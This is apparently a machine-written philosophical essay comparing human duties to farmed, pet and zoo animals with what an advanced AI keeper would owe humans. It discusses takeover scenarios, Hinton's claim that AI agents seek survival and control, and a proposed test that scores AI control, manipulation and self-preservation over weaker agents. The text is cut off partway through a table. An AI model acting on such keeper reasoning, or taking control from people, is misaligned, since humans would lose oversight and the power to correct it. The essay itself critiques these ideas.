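# Human duties to captive and domesticated animals as a mirror for AI duties to humans

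## What does it mean to compare humans under AI with animals under humans?

Humans decide where and how billions of other animals live, on farms and in homes, zoos and sanctuaries. Over the last two centuries, they have also set out their duties to those animals in statutes, industry codes and lists such as Britain's Five Freedoms of 1979. Advanced AI, meaning AI that exceeds humans in nearly all abilities, could one day hold similar power over people. In this comparison, the AI is the keeper and humans are the species in its care.

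The best-known version of the idea comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine feature about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The feature quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. The passage describes a hypothetical computer that runs a nation's economy or its nuclear defenses and comes to rank its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. This could happen without malice, because a machine that writes its own programs could write one that overrides its ethical instructions. Minsky supposedly said that once computers took control, people might never get it back and would live on only "at their sufferance," adding, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." In context, being kept as pets is the good outcome of a disaster, and the article doesn't discuss what the machines would owe the people they kept.

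It is not certain that Minsky said this. Muehlhauser (2016), a review of old AI forecasts, collected reasons to distrust Darrach's reporting. According to one historian, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations attributed to him. Bert Raphael, who helped lead the robot project, said that many of the direct quotes were imaginary or out of context. He also said that his team never demonstrated anything for Darrach, although the article describes Darrach following the robot down a corridor. The article misspells the robot's name, Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald." But the denials Muehlhauser found concern a different sentence, a forecast of human-level machines in three to eight years, which Minsky later called "made up." Muehlhauser was still looking for a copy of the rebuttal, so it remains unclear whether Minsky also denied the line about pets.

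American Heritage (2001) gives a gloomier version of the line than *Life* does. In its account, Minsky said, apparently in 1967, that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets." It seems safest to treat the remark as AI folklore attributed to Minsky.

### Zookeepers, mothers and shepherds

The physicist Max Tegmark developed the idea further in *Life 3.0*, which describes twelve possible futures. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes them, and three are directly relevant to how an AI might keep humans. In the zookeeper scenario, an omnipotent AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. In the benevolent dictator scenario, everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. In the protector god scenario, the AI maximizes human happiness by intervening only in ways that let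 people keep feeling in control of their destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists.

Judging from the summaries, the AI seems to be permanently more powerful than humans in all three scenarios. The scenarios differ in how people feel about this and how much they know. If a good life is one that feels good, the protector god is an excellent keeper and the zookeeper a bad one. Someone who wants to be in control, and not just feel in control, will find the protector god harder to admire.

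Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has compared humans under AI to a baby with its mother, a kinder comparison than animals under humans. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported his talk at a Las Vegas conference that August. Hinton said that any smart AI agent will soon acquire two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. He argued that trying to dominate such a system will fail, so developers should give it something like maternal instincts instead. As evidence, he said that a mother controlled by her baby is the only known case of a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one.

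The comparison with a mother and baby has problems. A baby's crying moves its mother because she already cares, and it gives the baby no say in where the family lives. The baby's "control" lasts only as long as her concern does. Evolution produced that concern, and AI developers have no ready substitute for it. A mother also expects her child to grow up, whereas a pet owner doesn't expect the pet to become independent. Humans might never catch up with an advanced AI, which would leave them closer to a cherished dog than to a child. Hinton also claims only that "most" of the caring AIs won't want to get rid of the instinct, and a few that did could be enough to matter.

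The most literal use of the comparison comes from three researchers at IBM. Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, propose a "Shepherd Test" for whether an AI relates to weaker agents as humans relate to animals. It has four components:

- nurturing and care, such as teaching or protecting the weaker agent;
- manipulation and control, meaning that the AI steers the weaker agent toward the AI's own goals;
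- instrumentalization, or using the weaker agent for the AI's long-term interests, even at the cost of its autonomy or existence;
- ethical justification and reflection, the ability to give a moral account of all this.

Their example is a household robot that shares a home with a cleaning robot, a toy robot that keeps breaking down and a simulated pet that needs charging. Its rewards depend only on how well the household runs. The household robot might free the cleaning robot when it is stuck, restrict the cleaning robot's movements to save energy, or leave the pet uncharged. Someone then asks the household robot why it acted as it did.

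The odd thing is what counts as a pass. The paper scores an AI from 0 to 1 on instrumentalization ($I$), control ($C$), care ($K$) and self-preservation ($P$), and the AI passes if each score reaches a threshold:

$$I \ge \tau_I, \quad C \ge \tau_C, \quad K \ge \tau_K, \quad P \ge \tau_P$$

The thresholds for use, control and self-preservation must lie far above 0.5. Care need only fall between two bounds, which the paper labels "bounded care" but does not specify. An AI that looked after its flock perfectly and took nothing from it would fail because it would score near zero on $I$. The prose lists ethical reflection as the fourth component, but the formula replaces it with self-preservation, so an AI could pass without any ethical reflection.

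Bouneffouf and colleagues also hold that an AI that passes would see the danger in "domesticating" humans, for instance by manipulating their preferences, and would avoid it. This is hard to reconcile with a criterion that demands a high degree of control over weaker agents, unless those agents exclude humans. The test makes more sense as a warning. The researchers themselves describe the threshold as potentially dangerous, and meeting their formula would show that an AI can behave like a dominant species without showing that it is a good keeper.

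### Four kinds of keeping

The *Life* article compares humans to pets, and Tegmark compares them to zoo animals. The Shepherd Test is named after someone who guards a flock and sometimes culls it. The choice of animal matters because people treat animals largely according to what they keep them for. A rabbit's prospects differ greatly depending on whether it is raised for meat, kept as a child's pet, exhibited or rescued, even though its capacity to suffer is the same in each case.

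Farmed animals supply meat, milk, eggs or wool. Nearly all are domesticated, meaning that generations of living and breeding under human control have changed the population genetically. The farmer chooses their mates and usually when they die, and has to recover the cost of their care from what they produce. Companion animals are mostly domesticated too, but people keep them for company. An owner tends to know the animal as an individual and may spend a lot on its health, but still decides whom it meets, whether it breeds and often when it dies.

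Zoos keep mainly wild species, for display, conservation, research and teaching. Visitors want to see the animals, but an animal might prefer to spend the day out of sight. Sanctuaries take in rescued animals for the animals' own sake, normally without trade, breeding or performance. Many of these animals could not survive if released, so even a sanctuary may control them for life.

*Animal welfare* means how an animal's life goes for the animal itself, which most scientists today understand as how the animal feels over time. Welfare therefore differs from productivity, since a hen can lay well and still feel wretched. Only animals with *sentience*, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, can have welfare in this sense. Researchers still disagree about whether insects are sentient, but there is no such dispute about humans. People do disagree about whether feelings are all that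 matters in a human life, and those who think other things matter too will want more from a keeper than pleasant conditions.

Animals cannot describe their feelings, so researchers rely on other signs. A well-known one is *stereotypic behavior*, such as a bear pacing the same few meters for hours or a parrot plucking out its own feathers. This kind of repetition suggests frustration or poor conditions, but those conditions may be in the past, because an animal can keep the habit after moving to a much better enclosure. The absence of such behavior doesn't prove much either, since an animal that lies still all day could be content or could have given up.

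### Predicting and prescribing

People use the comparison both to predict how AI will treat humans and to ask what AI *should* do for humans if it had a keeper's power. These two uses are easy to confuse, and the Shepherd Test mixes them by taking how humans actually treat animals as its benchmark and then presenting a pass as a kind of ethical competence.

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue against the prediction that humans will live as well-kept pets of AI. In the book's online supplement, *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?* explains that when engines replaced horses, some horses survived because they were still useful or because particular people loved them. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that humans would need one of the same two reasons, and that usefulness won't last because a sufficiently capable AI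 could rearrange the matter and energy that humans take up into something more efficient. For affection to be enough, according to *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI would have to enjoy having humans around more than it enjoys whatever it could build from the same atoms. The essay says that nobody yet knows how to produce such an AI, though people should certainly try. Another entry, *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, calls the death of everyone "overwhelmingly more likely."

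One can accept the horse story and still doubt that last step. Feeding and housing humanity would take a tiny share of the resources of an AI that had a whole solar system, so a faint concern for humans might be enough. That depends on whether the AI would give its weaker wants a small share of its resources or spend everything on its strongest one. Humans do give their weaker wants a share, and keep dogs while they build cities. But that is weak evidence about a machine, because people who love horses are mammals who have lived with horses for thousands of years, while what an AI wants will depend on how its developers train it.

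The prescriptive question of what an advanced AI would owe the humans in its care doesn't depend on whether that situation will ever arise. One can ask it while thinking it far more likely that there would be no humans left, or that no AI will ever have such power, just as a country can settle how it must treat prisoners of war while thinking war unlikely. One can also ask it without accepting that it would be right for anything to become humanity's keeper. A law on humane slaughter leaves open whether killing animals for food is right, and an account of good keeping leaves open the objection that it is wrong to make humans pets, even if their owner is kind.

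Human duties to animals offer a starting point for AI duties to humans, though probably a low one. If a keeper owes something to a pig, it is hard to see why an AI would owe less to a human, who can feel what the pig feels and can also say what is wrong, argue with the keeper and help make the rules. The standards for pigs contain little about those further abilities.

The answer is useful even to someone who shares Soares and Yudkowsky's pessimism. On their view, human survival depends on making an AI care about humans, but an AI could care about humans and still treat them badly. Many people love their horses yet stable them alone for most of the day, though horses are herd animals, and some of those horses sway from side to side for hours at the stable door. A developer who somehow made an AI fond of humans would still have to work out what that fondness should lead it to do.

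## Why would a keeper owe anything to those it keeps?

Most people think an owner who loses interest in their horses still has a duty to feed them. Philosophers have given four main explanations for such duties, and some fit an AI keeper better than others.

### Suffering

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wrote in 1789 that what matters about animals is not whether they can reason or talk but whether they can suffer. The philosopher Peter Singer built an argument about equality on this idea:

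1. Any being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering.
2. Similar interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them. To discount an interest because of its owner's species is *speciesism*, an arbitrary discrimination like racism or sexism.
3. So humans must give an animal's interest in not suffering the same weight as a similar human interest.

Hedberg, in *Animals, Relations, and the Laissez-Faire Intuition*, calls theories that derive duties from what an animal can feel or do "capacity-oriented." The argument carries over directly to AI, since humans can suffer whatever species or machine is looking after them. It may even favor humans if the AI feels nothing, because on a view like Singer's, such an AI would have goals but no interests to weigh against theirs.

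An AI that feels a great deal is more of a problem. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) imagines an AI capable of a trillion times more pleasure than any human. If only the total of pleasure and pain counts, that AI's minor amusements could outweigh a human life, even if the AI considers the human's interests fairly.

Singer's argument also gives the keeper no special role. A pig's pain is a reason for anyone to help, whether farmer or passer-by.

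### Ends in themselves

Immanuel Kant thought that people owe animals nothing directly. Cruelty to animals was wrong, in his view, because it makes people crueler to each other. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, thinks Kant's own principles lead elsewhere. Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of Fellow Creatures*, a summary of her 2018 book, starts from the claim that whatever is good must be good *for* someone. There is no neutral standpoint from which to rank those someones. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

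1. When people pursue what is good for them, they treat it as something that others have reason to respect.
2. Their only ground for doing so is that they are creatures for whom things can be good or bad.
3. Animals are such creatures too.
4. So people must value an animal's good for its own sake, and treat the animal as what Kant called an end in itself.

Chignell (2020), in a review of *Fellow Creatures*, illustrates the first step of Korsgaard's argument with someone who wants to walk into a restaurant and takes this as a reason for others not to block the way. He objects that Korsgaard gives no reason why something good for one person should count as good from everyone's point of view, beyond the fact that people do treat their own good that way, so a skeptic can ask whether they should.

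The same weak point matters more with an AI. Korsgaard holds that only beings with conscious selves have a good of their own. An unconscious AI would therefore have no good of its own to demand respect for, and it could ignore the good of others without being inconsistent. A conscious AI that objected, for its own sake, to being switched off would be demanding respect for its own good. It would then be hard for it to deny that things can be good or bad for humans too.

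Where Korsgaard's argument applies, it protects humans better than Singer's. She doesn't allow adding up goods across creatures, so the AI with a trillion times the pleasure couldn't outweigh anyone. She also accepts keeping pets and working animals only if it is compatible with their good and social institutions don't leave them wholly at the mercy of individual humans. By that standard, a single all-powerful AI would be an unacceptable keeper even if it were kind, because humans would have no protection if it changed.

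### Making someone dependent

In 2007, thousands of migrating wildebeest drowned in Kenya's Mara River, and nobody thought the tourists watching should have helped. But when a family in Buckinghamshire neglected 146 horses, ponies and donkeys, 32 of which died, people quickly condemned the family. Clare Palmer's book *Animal Ethics in Context* opens with these two cases. Wildebeest and horses can both suffer, so that capacity alone doesn't explain the different reactions.

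Palmer (2011), in an interview about *Animal Ethics in Context*, explains them by the history between humans and the animals:

1. Anyone who creates a dependent, vulnerable being has a special duty to care for it, as parents do.
2. Humans breed domesticated animals in ways that suit humans, and keep them in places where they can't fend for themselves.
3. So humans owe these animals care that they don't owe to independent wild animals.

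According to Palmer (2015), in *Against the View That We Are Normally Required to Assist Wild Animals*, capturing a wild animal creates a similar duty. People who had no part in a wild animal's troubles must not harm it, but they needn't help it. (Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka go further than care and treat domesticated animals as fellow members of a political community.)

On this view, what an AI owes people depends on how it became their keeper. If it seized the farms and power stations, it made people dependent and owes them care. If people instead handed over one job after another until nobody remembered how to run a power grid, the AI would have caused little of the dependence, and most of the duty would fall on the companies that built and sold it. Oddly, an AI that seized control would then owe people more than one that was given it. Some philosophers think special duties come from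 accepting them, as adoptive parents do, and on that account an AI that agreed to the job would also owe care.

Responsibility also becomes harder to assign over time. Palmer asks who should help a sick feral cat, generations after someone abandoned its ancestor. The same question would arise for people born into an AI's care long after its makers had died.

Hedberg doubts that keepers could be free of all duties just because they didn't cause the problem. Most people think a passer-by must rescue a drowning child, even a stranger's. Palmer explains this by saying that all humans now belong to a global community. Hedberg replies that the child would have had the same claim centuries ago, before any such community existed. He prefers a sliding scale, with a weak duty to help anyone in great need when helping takes little sacrifice, and stronger duties where there is a relationship. Even the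 weak duty could require a lot of an advanced AI, which might be able to feed a city as easily as a person pulls a child out of a pond.

### A contract with animals

Another tradition describes domestication as a deal. In *The Covenant of the Wild*, the writer Stephen Budiansky argued that wild animals chose to live near humans because they gained food and protection. The philosopher Bernard Rollin spoke of an "ancient contract" between farmers and their animals, which he thought industrial farming had broken. The argument is roughly this:

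1. Animals gave up their freedom and their natural defenses in exchange for food and protection.
2. Anyone who takes the benefits of a bargain must keep their side of it.
3. So humans, who take the milk, wool and meat, owe the animals food and protection.

In *The Idea of the Domesticated Animal Contract*, Palmer (1997) compares the idea of a contract between humans and domesticated animals with the social contracts of political philosophy. In Thomas Hobbes's version, free and equal people who understand the terms give up some liberty to leave a dangerous state of nature, and all of them gain. Domesticated animals also left the wild and lost some liberty, but they couldn't understand any terms and were never the humans' equals.

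It isn't clear that all domesticated animals gained from domestication. Budiansky points out that domesticated species have multiplied while most wild ones have declined. But Palmer asks whether humanity would be better off if alien invaders bred huge numbers of humans for their fat, their docility and the size of their babies.

Palmer's main objection to the idea of a contract with domesticated animals is that the animals can't leave. Breeding has left most of them unable to survive in the wild, and she argues that consent is meaningless without an alternative. This applies whether they are said to consent tacitly by accepting the food or it is claimed that they would consent if they understood the offer. Even Hobbes allowed subjects to resist a sovereign who tried to kill them. Palmer concludes that talk of a contract makes domination look like an agreement.

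Humans could do what the animals could not, at least at first. They could read the terms, bargain and refuse. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose that humans give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Their reasoning starts with a simple game in which humans and AI can each attack the other or leave it alone:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
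|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In the model, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each ends up with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have had if neither attacked. A peace treaty wouldn't help, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as trading computing power for a vaccine. Each deal gives each side 3, so after 1,667 deals both have gained more than the 5,000 they could have won by attacking.

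The model doesn't account for an AI that values later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that this would generally mean more deals were needed, but no number of deals would be enough if the AI were sufficiently impatient. If it values each deal at a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, an endless series is worth $3/(1-\delta)$, which exceeds 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. $\delta$ could be that high if deals are frequent, but this isn't guaranteed.

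Humans must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AI becomes better at everything. A lawyer who earns 1,000 dollars an hour and could do her taxes in half an hour gives up 500 dollars by doing them, so she is better off paying an accountant 300. In the same way, an AI short of computer chips might hire humans to look after its servers. But if it is short of energy, it would do better to take the power supply and let humans starve, because human workers need energy too.

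The trade argument gives an AI a reason to cooperate for as long as it benefits from cooperating, which is weaker than a duty. Humans would have the same kind of security that a hen has while she is laying. The argument also offers little protection to babies or the very ill, who have nothing to trade and most need a good keeper. If humans lose the power to refuse, Palmer's objection to the animal contract applies to them too, because their children would be born into a deal they never made and couldn't leave.

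### When the kept made the keeper

Unlike farm animals, humans would have built their AI keeper, and it may seem that the AI would owe them something for that.

Schwitzgebel thinks people who create a humanlike AI would owe it more than they owe a human stranger, because they are responsible for its existence and to a large extent for whether it is happy. He therefore rejects the related idea that an AI would have weaker claims on humans because it owes them its existence. He compares the AI's creators to parents, as Palmer does with people who breed animals.

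Many people think grown children owe their parents something, but mostly in return for years of care. A father who left before the birth has no claim on his child for conception alone. Humans might earn gratitude from AIs by treating them well, but Schwitzgebel expects that the first AIs with the moral status of persons, if they ever exist, will mostly be disposable property. An AI that feels nothing would have no benefit to be grateful for. If an AI did owe its makers a debt, it might owe only the few thousand people who built it.

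The main advantage humans have in making their keeper is the chance to shape its character, which sheep never had with a shepherd. By Palmer's reasoning, developers who build a system on which everyone comes to depend owe those people care, which plausibly includes making sure the system will look after them.

### Would a superior mind have the right to keep humans?

People often defend the way humans treat animals by pointing to human intelligence. Anyone who expects AI to become much more intelligent than humans should be nervous about that defense:

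1. Humans may confine and use animals because humans are far more intelligent.
2. An advanced AI would be far more intelligent than humans.
3. So an advanced AI may confine and use humans.

One reply is that intelligence isn't enough. Schwitzgebel assumes that an AI with no conscious experience falls far short of being a person. But a conscious AI might matter more than a human, and Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* describes three ways this could happen. The AI might have far more of what makes humans matter, such as pleasure, rationality or the capacity for friendship. It might have some valuable capacity that humans can't conceive of, just as a sea turtle can't understand cryptocurrency. Or it might be hard to count as one individual or many, since an AI that can split into a hundred copies and merge again might deserve more weight than one person, though not clearly as much as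 a hundred.

The usual answer is that personhood is a threshold. People don't give extra moral weight to those who feel more joy and suffering or are more rational than others. Everyone above the threshold counts equally, so a superhuman AI would be a human's equal, as a genius already is. Schwitzgebel finds this kind of equality attractive, but he sees two ways an AI might still count for more. It might have so much more of the relevant quality that it differs from humans in kind. Or it might have equal status in principle but deserve more weight in practice, as when utilitarians put humans before mice because human experiences are richer.

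Humans have tended to set the threshold for being owed duties just below themselves, and an AI could do the same. Korsgaard avoids this problem by refusing to rank creatures. Her position is probably the strongest answer humans could give an AI, but to use it they would have to stop citing their own superiority as an excuse for factory farming.

Even if an AI mattered more than humans, that wouldn't entitle it to treat them however it liked. Most people would save a baby from a burning house before a dog, but they don't conclude that the baby's family may torture the dog. In California, torturing a dog is punishable by up to three years in prison. An AI that ranked humans where humans rank dogs would still owe them at least that much protection.

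## What do the Five Freedoms and Five Domains demand, and what would they demand for humans?

In 1964, the British campaigner Ruth Harrison published *Animal Machines*, a book about factory farming. Partly in response, the government set up a committee of inquiry under the zoologist Francis Brambell, which reported in December 1965. *Fifty years of the Five Freedoms* (2015), an article by Brooke, a charity for working horses and donkeys, describes the report's best-known recommendation, that farm animals should have enough freedom to stand up, lie down, turn around, stretch their limbs and groom themselves. This is a low standard, since even a prisoner in a cell two meters square has all five freedoms.

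Brambell (1967) explained some of the thinking behind the report in *Professor Brambell's Address to the Society for Veterinary Ethology*. He argued that productivity does not prove welfare, since active people who have to stop moving around may put on weight without being content. He also repeated his committee's principle that anyone who has a creature "wholly and continuously under control" must accept total responsibility for it. Under that principle, an AI that ran everything people depended on would have few grounds for denying responsibility for them.

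John Webster, a veterinary scientist who joined the government's farm animal advisory committee in 1979, thought that Brambell's freedoms left out most of what goes wrong on farms. For example, a cow with room to turn around may still be lame. He therefore proposed a broader list. Webster (2016), in *Animal Welfare*, traces the name "Five Freedoms" to a 1941 speech by Franklin Roosevelt, which set out four freedoms for people: freedom of speech, freedom of worship, freedom from want and freedom from fear. The list for animals left out speech and worship.

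The committee became the Farm Animal Welfare Council. The wording that most people still use comes from the Farm Animal Welfare Council's *Report on Priorities for Animal Welfare Research and Development* (1993), which pairs each freedom with a provision, meaning what the keeper has to do about it:

1. *Freedom from thirst, hunger and malnutrition.* The animal can always reach fresh water and gets a diet that keeps it healthy and vigorous.
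2. *Freedom from discomfort.* It has suitable surroundings, with shelter and somewhere comfortable to rest.
3. *Freedom from pain, injury or disease.* The keeper prevents these, or diagnoses and treats them quickly.
4. *Freedom to express normal behavior.* The animal has enough space, proper facilities and the company of its own kind.
5. *Freedom from fear and distress.* Its conditions and treatment don't cause mental suffering.

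The Council called the freedoms "ideal states rather than standards for acceptable welfare," and expected compromises with the needs of an efficient livestock industry. The freedoms also sometimes conflict with each other. FAWC (the usual name for both the Council and the committee that replaced it) says in its advice on transport that animals in a truck need room to behave normally, but may fall over if they have too much.

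### Is freedom from hunger possible?

David Mellor, an animal welfare scientist in New Zealand, thinks the word "freedom" implies more than keepers can provide. In *Updating Animal Welfare Thinking* (2016), he points out that hunger, thirst, pain and breathlessness keep animals alive by making them eat, drink, protect an injured leg or breathe harder. A keeper can relieve these feelings for a while, but they have to come back. *A Critique of FAWC's Five Freedoms* (McCulloch, 2012) notes that an animal that never felt hungry wouldn't eat and would starve.

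Fear, boredom and loneliness depend more on how an animal perceives its surroundings. A keeper who gives a lonely sheep a flock may replace the loneliness with something pleasant. But Mellor thinks it is obvious that no animal ever escapes everything on the list, including fear. "Freedom from" originally meant "as free as possible from," but he complains that most of the hundreds of publications that have since printed the list left out that caveat. Their readers may then blame a farmer if an animal feels any hunger or fear at all.

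Webster replied two months later in the same journal that he had never meant the list as a full account of what animals feel, only as "a memorable set of signposts to right action." He compared others' longer lists to inflating the Ten Commandments into the Book of Leviticus. He and Mellor disagree mostly about whom the list is for. Mellor is right that it describes impossible states, but a farmhand can follow it and refill the water trough without knowing that thirst will return.

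A more serious problem is that ideals don't set a minimum that keepers must meet. McCulloch, who otherwise defends the Five Freedoms, concedes that they can't determine what level of welfare is good enough. RSPCA Australia's *What are the Five Freedoms of animal welfare?* adds that they offer no good basis for grading how bad a problem is. A hen that panics once a month and one that panics every hour both lack freedom from fear.

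### Grading a life, domain by domain

Mellor and a colleague designed the Five Domains model in 1994 to judge how much experiments harm animals. New Zealand has required its animal ethics committees to use it since 1997, and other people now apply it to farms, zoos and pets. Mellor, Beausoleil and colleagues (2020), in *The 2020 Five Domains Model*, describe the current version. Here is how it might work for a horse that spends most of the day alone in a stable:

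1. *Nutrition.* The assessor checks the horse's food and water. A concentrated feed may supply every nutrient it needs.
2. *Physical environment.* This covers conditions such as temperature, noise, light, air and flooring. The stable is dry and has soft bedding.
3. *Health.* The horse has no injury or disease, but it has lost muscle because it rarely gets to run.
4. *Behavioral interactions.* The assessor looks at how the horse deals with its surroundings, other animals and people. It finishes in minutes a meal that would have taken hours of grazing, and it can hear other horses but can't join them.
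5. *Mental state.* From all this evidence, the assessor infers what the horse feels. It is probably comfortable and well fed, but also frustrated and lonely.

The assessor needs evidence from the animal as well as the stable. A protruding nail is a risk, but the assessor records pain only if the horse has hurt itself, and records enjoyment of a ball only if the horse plays with it.

Assessors grade harms from A (none) to E (very severe), depending on how intense the bad feelings are and how long they last. They grade good experiences from 0 to +++, depending on what opportunities the animal has, whether it uses them and how much it seems to enjoy them. Mellor and colleagues rejected numerical grades because these would imply more precision than anyone has. They make a partial exception for friendly contact with humans, where an assessor scores frequency, variety, duration and form from 0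 to 3 each and adds up the scores. The maximum is 12, but if any of the four scores is 0, the total is also 0. Even these totals are only a guide for comparing the same situation at different times.

Nobody combines the Five Domains grades for harms and good experiences into an overall score, because nobody knows how much good experience offsets a given harm. Webster, who likes the model for research, asks how much affection would make up for a dairy cow's chronic lameness. He thinks keepers should fix the lameness rather than try to compensate for it.

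The original Five Domains model covered only bad feelings: thirst, hunger, anxiety, fear, pain and a catchall called "distress." From the early 2000s, researchers paid more attention to pleasure. They reasoned that relieving an animal's thirst only brings it back to neutral, and a life spent at neutral isn't a good one. In 2015, Mellor and Beausoleil therefore added good experiences, such as varied food, basking in the sun and the company of familiar animals, to the model. McCulloch thinks the contrast with the Five Freedoms is overdrawn, because an animal that had all five freedoms should have good welfare. That seems right if we read "normal behavior" broadly, since a pig that can root, play and sleep beside other pigs is probably enjoying itself.

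In 2020, Mellor and colleagues renamed the fourth domain, previously "behavior," and gave contact with humans its own heading. They wanted assessors to look at *agency*, an animal's ability to pursue its own goals. Littlewood, Heslop and Cobb (2023), in *The agency domain and behavioral interactions*, divide agency into three parts. An animal has *choice* if it can select between two or more options, and *control* if its own actions predictably get the result it wants. *Challenge* means a task that takes skill and attention but that the animal can master. Littlewood and colleagues hold that blocking an animal's agency in itself harms its welfare, a view based partly on experiments with control and choice.

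The change has since reached the model's advice for keepers. In *Updating the Five Provisions*, Littlewood, Beausoleil and Mellor (2026) replaced the heading "Appropriate Behaviour" with "Appropriate Choices." They argue that options that all lead to the same result aren't real choices. They also want animals to be able to influence or avoid their contact with people. A hamster held in a child's hand can't avoid contact the way a cat that is free to walk away can.

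### A life worth living

The Farm Animal Welfare Council's *Farm Animal Welfare in Great Britain* (2009) urged the government to look beyond cruelty and unnecessary suffering. The Council proposed judging an animal's life as a whole on a three-level scale: a life not worth living, a life worth living and a good life. According to *Recent Reports and Comments* from UFAW, a British animal welfare charity, the Council wanted every farm animal to have a life worth living and a growing number to have a good one.

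*Farm Animal Welfare Council*, an article about the report, quotes the report's conditions for a good life. They include the best veterinary care, a ban on most mutilations, choices within the animal's environment, opportunities for pleasure and interest, and "harmless wants," the Council's term for things an animal would like but could live without. Under the older approach, farmers had no duty to satisfy these wants.

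Webster distrusts the scale because humans, rather than the animals, make the judgment. A callous farmer may think a badly lame cow's life is worth living as long as she gives milk, and a doting owner may think the same of a dying dog because it still returns affection. Webster remarks that a teenager, or a family under colonial rule, might respond to such treatment by asking, "What right have you to tell me how I feel?" Humans might well ask the same of an AI that declared their lives worth living.

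### Rewriting the Five Freedoms for humans

Here is one way to adapt the 1993 list for people in the care of an AI:

| Freedom | What the AI would have to provide |
|---|---|
| From unwanted thirst, hunger and malnutrition | Reliable food and water that suit people's tastes and beliefs |
| From unwanted discomfort | Homes that are warm, quiet and private |
| From unwanted pain, injury or disease | Prevention, quick diagnosis and treatment, which adults may refuse |
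| To live a human life | The means to work, learn, worship, argue and take part in politics, and real effects when people do |
| From fear and distress, including fear of the AI | Kind treatment, and limits on the AI's power that people can check |

The first three freedoms change very little in the human version. People need food, shelter and medicine much as pigs do, and a decent prison provides all three. But people sometimes choose hunger or pain, as many Muslims do when they fast during Ramadan and runners do when they enter a marathon. An AI that took the original list literally would try to stop them, so the human version covers only hunger and pain that people don't want. Medical treatment also requires a person's consent, which vets don't seek from pigs.

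Freedom from fear has to include freedom from fear of the keeper. Mellor and colleagues count a person's mere presence as a possible harm to an animal that remembers rough treatment. A pig with a gentle handler, though, may well stop worrying. Brambell thought that most animals have far less "imaginative anticipation" than humans and live more in the present. People whose AI had always treated them well could still worry about what it would do next year.

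Kind treatment, which is roughly what the 1993 provision requires, wouldn't remove that worry. Roosevelt's original freedom from fear is a better guide. He wanted countries to disarm until none was *able* to attack its neighbors, however friendly it was at the time. The equivalent for an AI would be limits on its power that people could verify. Without them, the easiest way for an AI to prevent fear might be to hide, like the protector god in Tegmark's scenario, since people can't fear a keeper they don't know they have.

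### What is normal behavior for a human?

"Normal behavior" was hard to define even for animals. According to *Animal Welfare Certification Schemes in a Knowledge Society*, a 2025 review, the 1979 version of the Five Freedoms included only "most normal patterns of behavior." Webster doesn't think the phrase should cover complete sexual freedom or the freedom to harm other animals.

Natural behavior isn't always good for the animal that performs it. Antelopes naturally run from lions, but zoos don't expose them to lions to improve their welfare. Some wild animals seem to prefer a less natural life once they have tried one. In 1964, people in Kenya captured a group of African buffalo whose home had become unlivable and held them in pens before releasing them into Nairobi National Park. After their release, the buffalo kept returning to the buildings at nightfall, and one tried to enter the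 parks director's office.

There may be no normal behavior to copy. Littlewood and colleagues (2023) note that breeding has changed some domesticated species so much that their wild relatives are a poor guide, and that individuals within a species want different things.

A better question might be whether the animal wants to do something and can't. Brambell expected much less stress in a battery hen that never feels the urge to brood, because the farmer takes her eggs away, than in a cockerel that wants to crow but can't stand up properly to do it because his cage is too low. Webster now thinks the list should promise "freedom of choice" instead of normal behavior, within limits, since some animals would eat themselves to death if they could.

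The case for dropping "normal" is even stronger for humans. Normal human behavior includes work, learning, worship, argument and politics, but slavery, blood feuds and child marriage were also normal in many societies, and an AI shouldn't preserve them for that reason. There is also no single normal life to provide for, since a monk, a trawler captain and a mayor might all be miserable if they had to swap places.

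Webster's freedom of choice covers much of this. An AI could leave each person to decide what work to do, what to study and which god to worship, if any. Argument and politics are harder because people argue to change what others do, including, here, what the AI does. If the AI offered a debating society as a leisure activity but no debate ever changed what it did, joining wouldn't amount to taking part in politics. A vote that has the same outcome whichever way it goes isn't a real choice by the standard that Littlewood and colleagues set for animals in 2026.

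An AI that abolished politics would be settling, by itself, human arguments about how people ought to live. It might defend this by comparing politics to fighting among stags, which is natural but leaves many of them injured, and politics does sometimes lead to war. But stags don't argue about how deer ought to live, so a gamekeeper who separates two of them isn't settling such an argument. The AI would also have to decide which human wants were harmless, and it might not count a wish to replace it as one of them.

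### A town with everything provided

Ashcombe is an invented town of 10,000 people. An AI feeds and houses them, keeps the streets safe and runs an excellent hospital. Residents can choose from hundreds of dishes, decorate their apartments and join any of 40 choirs. The AI decides what to build, what the schools teach, what the town produces and who may move in. The residents elect a council, but its resolutions don't change what the AI does.

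Ashcombe does almost perfectly on the 1993 list. Nobody is hungry, cold or without a doctor, and few people are afraid. The residents also have space, facilities and the company of their own kind, which is all that the provision for normal behavior requires. The Five Domains are more demanding. This table adapts them for humans and gives Ashcombe a plausible grade for each, with harm first and good experiences second:

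| Domain | What to look for in humans | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nutrition | Healthy food that people like and can share | A, +++ |
| 2. Physical environment | Comfortable, private homes and pleasant public places | A, ++ |
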